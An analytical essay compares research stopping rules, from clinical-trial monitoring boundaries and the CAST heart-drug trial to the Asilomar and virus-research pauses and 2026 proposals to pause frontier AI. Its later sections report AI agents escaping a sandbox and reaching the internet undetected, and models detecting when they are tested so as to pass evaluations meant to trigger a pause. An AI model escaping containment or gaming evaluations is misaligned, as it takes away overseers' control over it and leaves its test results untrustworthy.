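Large trials therefore often have a data monitoring committee, a group of doctors and statisticians who have no other part in the trial. At planned intervals, the committee looks at the unblinded results, which show how each group of patients is doing. It then advises the sponsor, usually a drug company, to continue, change or stop the trial. The law firm King & Spalding says that usually nobody else can see unblinded data on both safety and effectiveness while a trial is running. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stressed in draft guidance from 2024 that a committee needs both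 kinds of data. A side effect that would be intolerable in a useless drug might be acceptable in one that halves the death rate.

A sponsor with a financial stake in a drug might explain away early deaths or change the trial after seeing early results, for example by recruiting healthier patients. This is one reason to keep those results from the sponsor. The sponsor still convenes the data monitoring committee and makes the final decision. US rules require a committee only for research on emergency patients who can't give consent, as the law firm Hall Render (2024) points out.

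### Why the stopping rule has to come first

Researchers conventionally call a result significant if a useless drug would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. If they test once, they have a 5% chance of a false alarm. If they test five times as the data come in, and stop at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%.

Five tests at the 5% level on five separate groups of patients would give at least one false alarm about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>). The rate for five looks at a single trial is lower because each look includes all the earlier data, so the tests partly repeat one another, as Lakens explains in *Sequential Analysis*. But a committee that kept testing at the 5% level indefinitely would eventually find a "significant" difference in any trial. It therefore has to decide the number of looks, or at least how to adjust for extra ones,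 before it sees the results.

O'Brien and Fleming published a popular solution in 1979. It uses a score, Z, which is the difference between the groups divided by the typical size of a chance difference. In a trial that counts deaths in two equal groups, Z is roughly

Z = (deaths in one group − deaths in the other) / √(total deaths)

With a single test, a Z of 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. With five equally spaced looks at the data, the boundary for Z at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k). The Z values and probabilities below come from University of Athens course notes. The death counts are invented for a trial with 100 deaths between looks.

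| Look | Total deaths | Z needed to stop | Chance of so large a difference at this look if the drug does nothing | Smallest split that stops the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.56 | about 0.0005% | 73 to 27 |
| 2 | 200 | 3.23 | 0.12% | 123 to 77 |
| 3 | 300 | 2.63 | 0.84% | 173 to 127 |
| 4 | 400 | 2.28 | 2.26% | 223 to 177 |
| 5 | 500 | 2.04 | 4.14% | 273 to 227 |

The boundary falls steeply, but the gap it requires is 46 deaths at every look. A gap of that size is much stronger evidence among 100 deaths than among 500. Stopping early therefore requires overwhelming evidence, while the final test is nearly as easy to pass as it would be without the earlier looks. In the Athens example, the four extra looks increase the trial's maximum size by only about 3%.

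Slides from the University of Washington (2023) describe a simpler rule, the Haybittle-Peto boundary. In its modified form, the committee stops the trial at any interim look if the chance of such a difference is below 0.1%.

Committees often accept weaker evidence for stopping a trial because of harm than because of benefit. The threshold rule from the first section supports this. If a committee wrongly stops a trial of an unproven drug, patients may lose a treatment that might have worked, but if it wrongly continues, more of them may die.

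### The heart drugs that killed patients

People who survive a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if they have many extra heartbeats. In the 1980s, doctors gave such patients drugs that suppressed the extra beats, on the reasonable but untested assumption that this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, tested three of the drugs. The researchers included only patients whose extra beats one of the drugs could suppress, then gave them either that drug or a placebo.

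The trial's safety board reviewed the interim data on 11 April 1989. According to the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the board was surprised to find that 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the figure for the placebo group as 22 of 725. By the rough formula above, Z was 34/√78, or 3.85. CAST had its own boundaries, but this score would have crossed every boundary in the table except the first.

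The trial stopped using both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among the 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among the 743 on placebo. At the placebo group's death rate, about 26 of the 755 would have died, so the drugs probably killed around 37 people in the trial. Doctors had also been prescribing both drugs to patients outside the trial.

The board could recognise the danger because it was counting deaths. If it had monitored extra heartbeats instead, it would have concluded that the drugs were working.

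The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine, under a revised plan as CAST II. NHLBI's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* records that researchers stopped CAST II early as well, because moricizine also caused excess deaths and cardiac arrests. With hindsight, the 1989 stop was too narrow, but the board had no comparable evidence against moricizine at the time, and without a trial doctors might have gone on prescribing it.

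### Gene splicing and the Asilomar meeting

In 1974, biologists stopped some experiments although nobody had observed any harm, unlike a monitoring committee, which counts harm that has already happened. They had just learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, and some worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance.

In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The letter urged caution about inserting other animal DNA but didn't ask anyone to stop. Other genetics research continued. The request had no legal force, but Berg later wrote that researchers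 around the world had observed it.

In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to restart paused research on recombinant DNA. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk. Low-risk experiments needed ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. A few kinds of experiment remained off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these ideas into binding rules for its grants. It relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

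Critics disagree about what this achieved. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think that the fears were baseless and the rules were a waste of effort. Others object that the scientists who wanted to do the research also decided when it was safe, and that they left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was not satisfied either, and in 1976 it imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT.

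A stop can be sensible even if it turns out to have been needless, which weakens Watson's complaint. This one delayed a small part of a new field for several months, and nobody could have known beforehand that the risk was low. Berg himself doubted that the method would work as well once companies did much of the research. In 1974, most people who could splice genes worked at universities and could agree among themselves to stop without losing any sales.

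### The pause in funding for virus research

The US government stopped some research in October 2014 by withholding funding. That summer, a federal laboratory had potentially exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. Scientists were also arguing about experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets.

The White House suspended new federal funding for work that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air between mammals. It asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. Testing natural viruses was exempt unless the tests were likely to have the same effect, and the order didn't cover privately funded work. The pause affected about 20 projects, and NIH later let roughly half of them continue, including some that were developing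 animals for testing MERS treatments.

The pause had no set end date and lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a system under which a panel reviews the riskiest proposals before NIH funds them. Critics complained that the panel's members and discussions were secret and that it reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another suspension of funding for dangerous experiments of this kind.

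Much depends on who applies a stopping rule. In 2016, NIH decided that the pause did not cover experiments on bat coronaviruses that the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance was running with a laboratory in Wuhan. It added a condition to the grant: if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, the researchers had to stop and tell NIH. The rule was clear and measurable, but the researchers had to apply it to their own work. In 2021, NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report an experiment in which mice infected with an altered virus became sicker. EcoHealth disputed this. NIH also said that the viruses involved were too different from the one that causes covid-19 to have become it.

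### The letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose one if the companies refused. Developers and independent experts were to use the time to agree on safety rules. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

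No laboratory paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Musk had already founded his own AI company that month.

The trigger was also poor, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much computing power it had used for GPT-4, and nobody can be sure how powerful a model will be before training it. A company could have complied without changing its plans. In April 2023, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time.

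### When the companies' leaders agreed

Fortune (2026) reported that on 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case it became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed within nine hours. These executives could have halted a training run that afternoon, but none announced how fast development should proceed, what would trigger a slowdown or when it would begin.

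David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the proposal was a bid to capture the regulators. The challenge is fair, although Amodei's case depends on the companies acting together, and in February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused training for a second time in late September, but only after its agents had again escaped from a sandbox.

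Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. Anthropic's lead is a good reason for someone other than Amodei to set the pace, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

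Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, making subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, or even for an exemption from antitrust law.

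Under American antitrust law, courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms. But they usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons, and a joint AI pause looks a lot like such an agreement. Felstead adds that courts may not accept safety as a defence. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

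The lawsuit may still struggle because the plaintiffs have to prove that there was an agreement, and four executives praising the same essay did not obviously commit their companies to anything. A pause that worked would be easier to challenge legally. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, other developers pause similar models, and everyone resumes once the model meets set safety thresholds. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but a contract with inspections and penalties would be evidence of an agreement. Hiring a common auditor who orders the pauses carries a risk between the two.

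Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for one. That is true of the safety work each company does by itself, but agreeing to a binding pause without a waiver would be legally risky. Guidance from the antitrust authorities would help, but a law requiring every developer to stop under the same conditions would help more, because companies that stopped to comply with it wouldn't be conspiring.

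### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban any AI system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the overthrow of humanity. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department has opened and set rules for reviewing models.

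Under a bill proposed by Casar and Sen. Bernie Sanders to ban artificial superintelligence, individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Employees of several AI companies endorsed it, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

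The restart condition is clearer than in most calls for a pause, but a president or Congress opposed to advanced AI could easily prolong the stop by leaving the department without staff or rules.

A more serious problem with the trigger is that the bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors, in their press release, credit today's models with that ability and with another listed trait, hacking into computers. By their account, then, the bill would outlaw models that people already use and make possessing them a crime. Some supporters may want that, but a law meant to catch future systems needs a trigger that current ones don't already meet.

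In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the earlier bill, which uses the term once without defining it.

A measurable trigger may be possible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that month that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the use of AI in research caused most of the acceleration. Legislators could set a limit on such a figure and name an independent body to calculate it. Disputes would then at least be about a number, although companies near the limit would contest the estimate because of its margin of error.

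### What a delay is worth

The best argument for a pause is that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the length grows 2.8-fold in six months and eightfold in a year, so safety researchers are always studying models that are about to be replaced. Anthropic also warned in June that rare faults in today's models could multiply as those models build their successors. People might then be unable to correct the faults.

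A pause in AI development would delay its benefits. Amodei, who wants to slow down, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a great many people would die because of an unnecessary year of delay.

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends heavily on how well researchers use the time. Suppose a six-month pause forgoes 6 units of benefits, and a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of damage. If the pause cuts the damage from a dangerous system by 10%, a warranted pause prevents 100 units of damage, for a net gain of 94. By the threshold rule, pausing is worthwhile if the chance that such a system is coming exceeds 6/(6 + 94), or 6%. If the pause cuts the damage by only 1%, the net gain is 4 units and the threshold is 6/(6 + 4), or 60%. Two people who agree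 about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about a pause if one thinks six months of safety research would achieve little.

Competition limits how long a pause can last. Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones. If the lead were eight months, a complete stop of four months would halve it, and a stop of a year would leave them four months behind. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never shows how a small lead in models would turn into military domination. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to achieve it. These objections weaken the case against a longer pause, but they don't establish how far behind a country could safely fall.

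An agreement with China would remove much of this problem if each side could check that the other had stopped. Large training sites are easy to find, but inspectors would have much more trouble detecting research that uses fewer chips, such as agents looking for better training methods. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents found a way onto the internet in July, and the company took nearly two weeks to discover it. A foreign inspector would know far less than OpenAI did about what its machines were running.

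In March 2026, Sanders introduced a bill to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). A halt on construction would be easier to monitor than a halt on training, because satellite photographs would show whether builders were complying. But companies could continue training new models in their existing data centres.

### What makes a research stop hold

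| Stop | Trigger | Who decides | Who has to stop | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST, 1989 | Deaths, compared with a boundary set in advance | The sponsor, advised by an independent board | One trial | None for the two drugs |
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Two listed kinds of experiment | The researchers | A small field, worldwide | Agreement on precautions |
| Virus research, 2014 | The likely result of an experiment | The government that paid for it | About 20 projects | A new system of review |
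| AI letter, 2023 | Being "more powerful" than GPT-4 | Each company | Every AI laboratory | Six months or more, to agree on safety rules |
| AI ban bill, 2026 | Human-level ability or any of six traits | Congress, then a new department | Everyone under US law | The department's rules, for the pause only |

An independent decision-maker is not always necessary. The gene-splicing moratorium held even though the researchers were judging their own work, probably because they were few, knew one another, and lost little from a few months' delay. AI companies are also few, but each has billions of dollars at stake and good reason to suspect that a rival will cheat.

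A research pause can work without a precise trigger if one funder controls the money. The pause on virus research depended on a guess about what an experiment would produce, and NIH could settle doubtful cases because it paid for the work. No single funder has that power over AI. A government could get some of it by licensing large training runs, but only within its own borders.

The scheme by Alaga and Schuett comes closest to a clinical trial, since a failed test triggers the pause and meeting a set standard ends it. A common auditor would also give it an independent judge. Its weak point is the test, because results can be less reliable than the death counts CAST's board used. AI models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a model might pass a test that should have triggered a pause.
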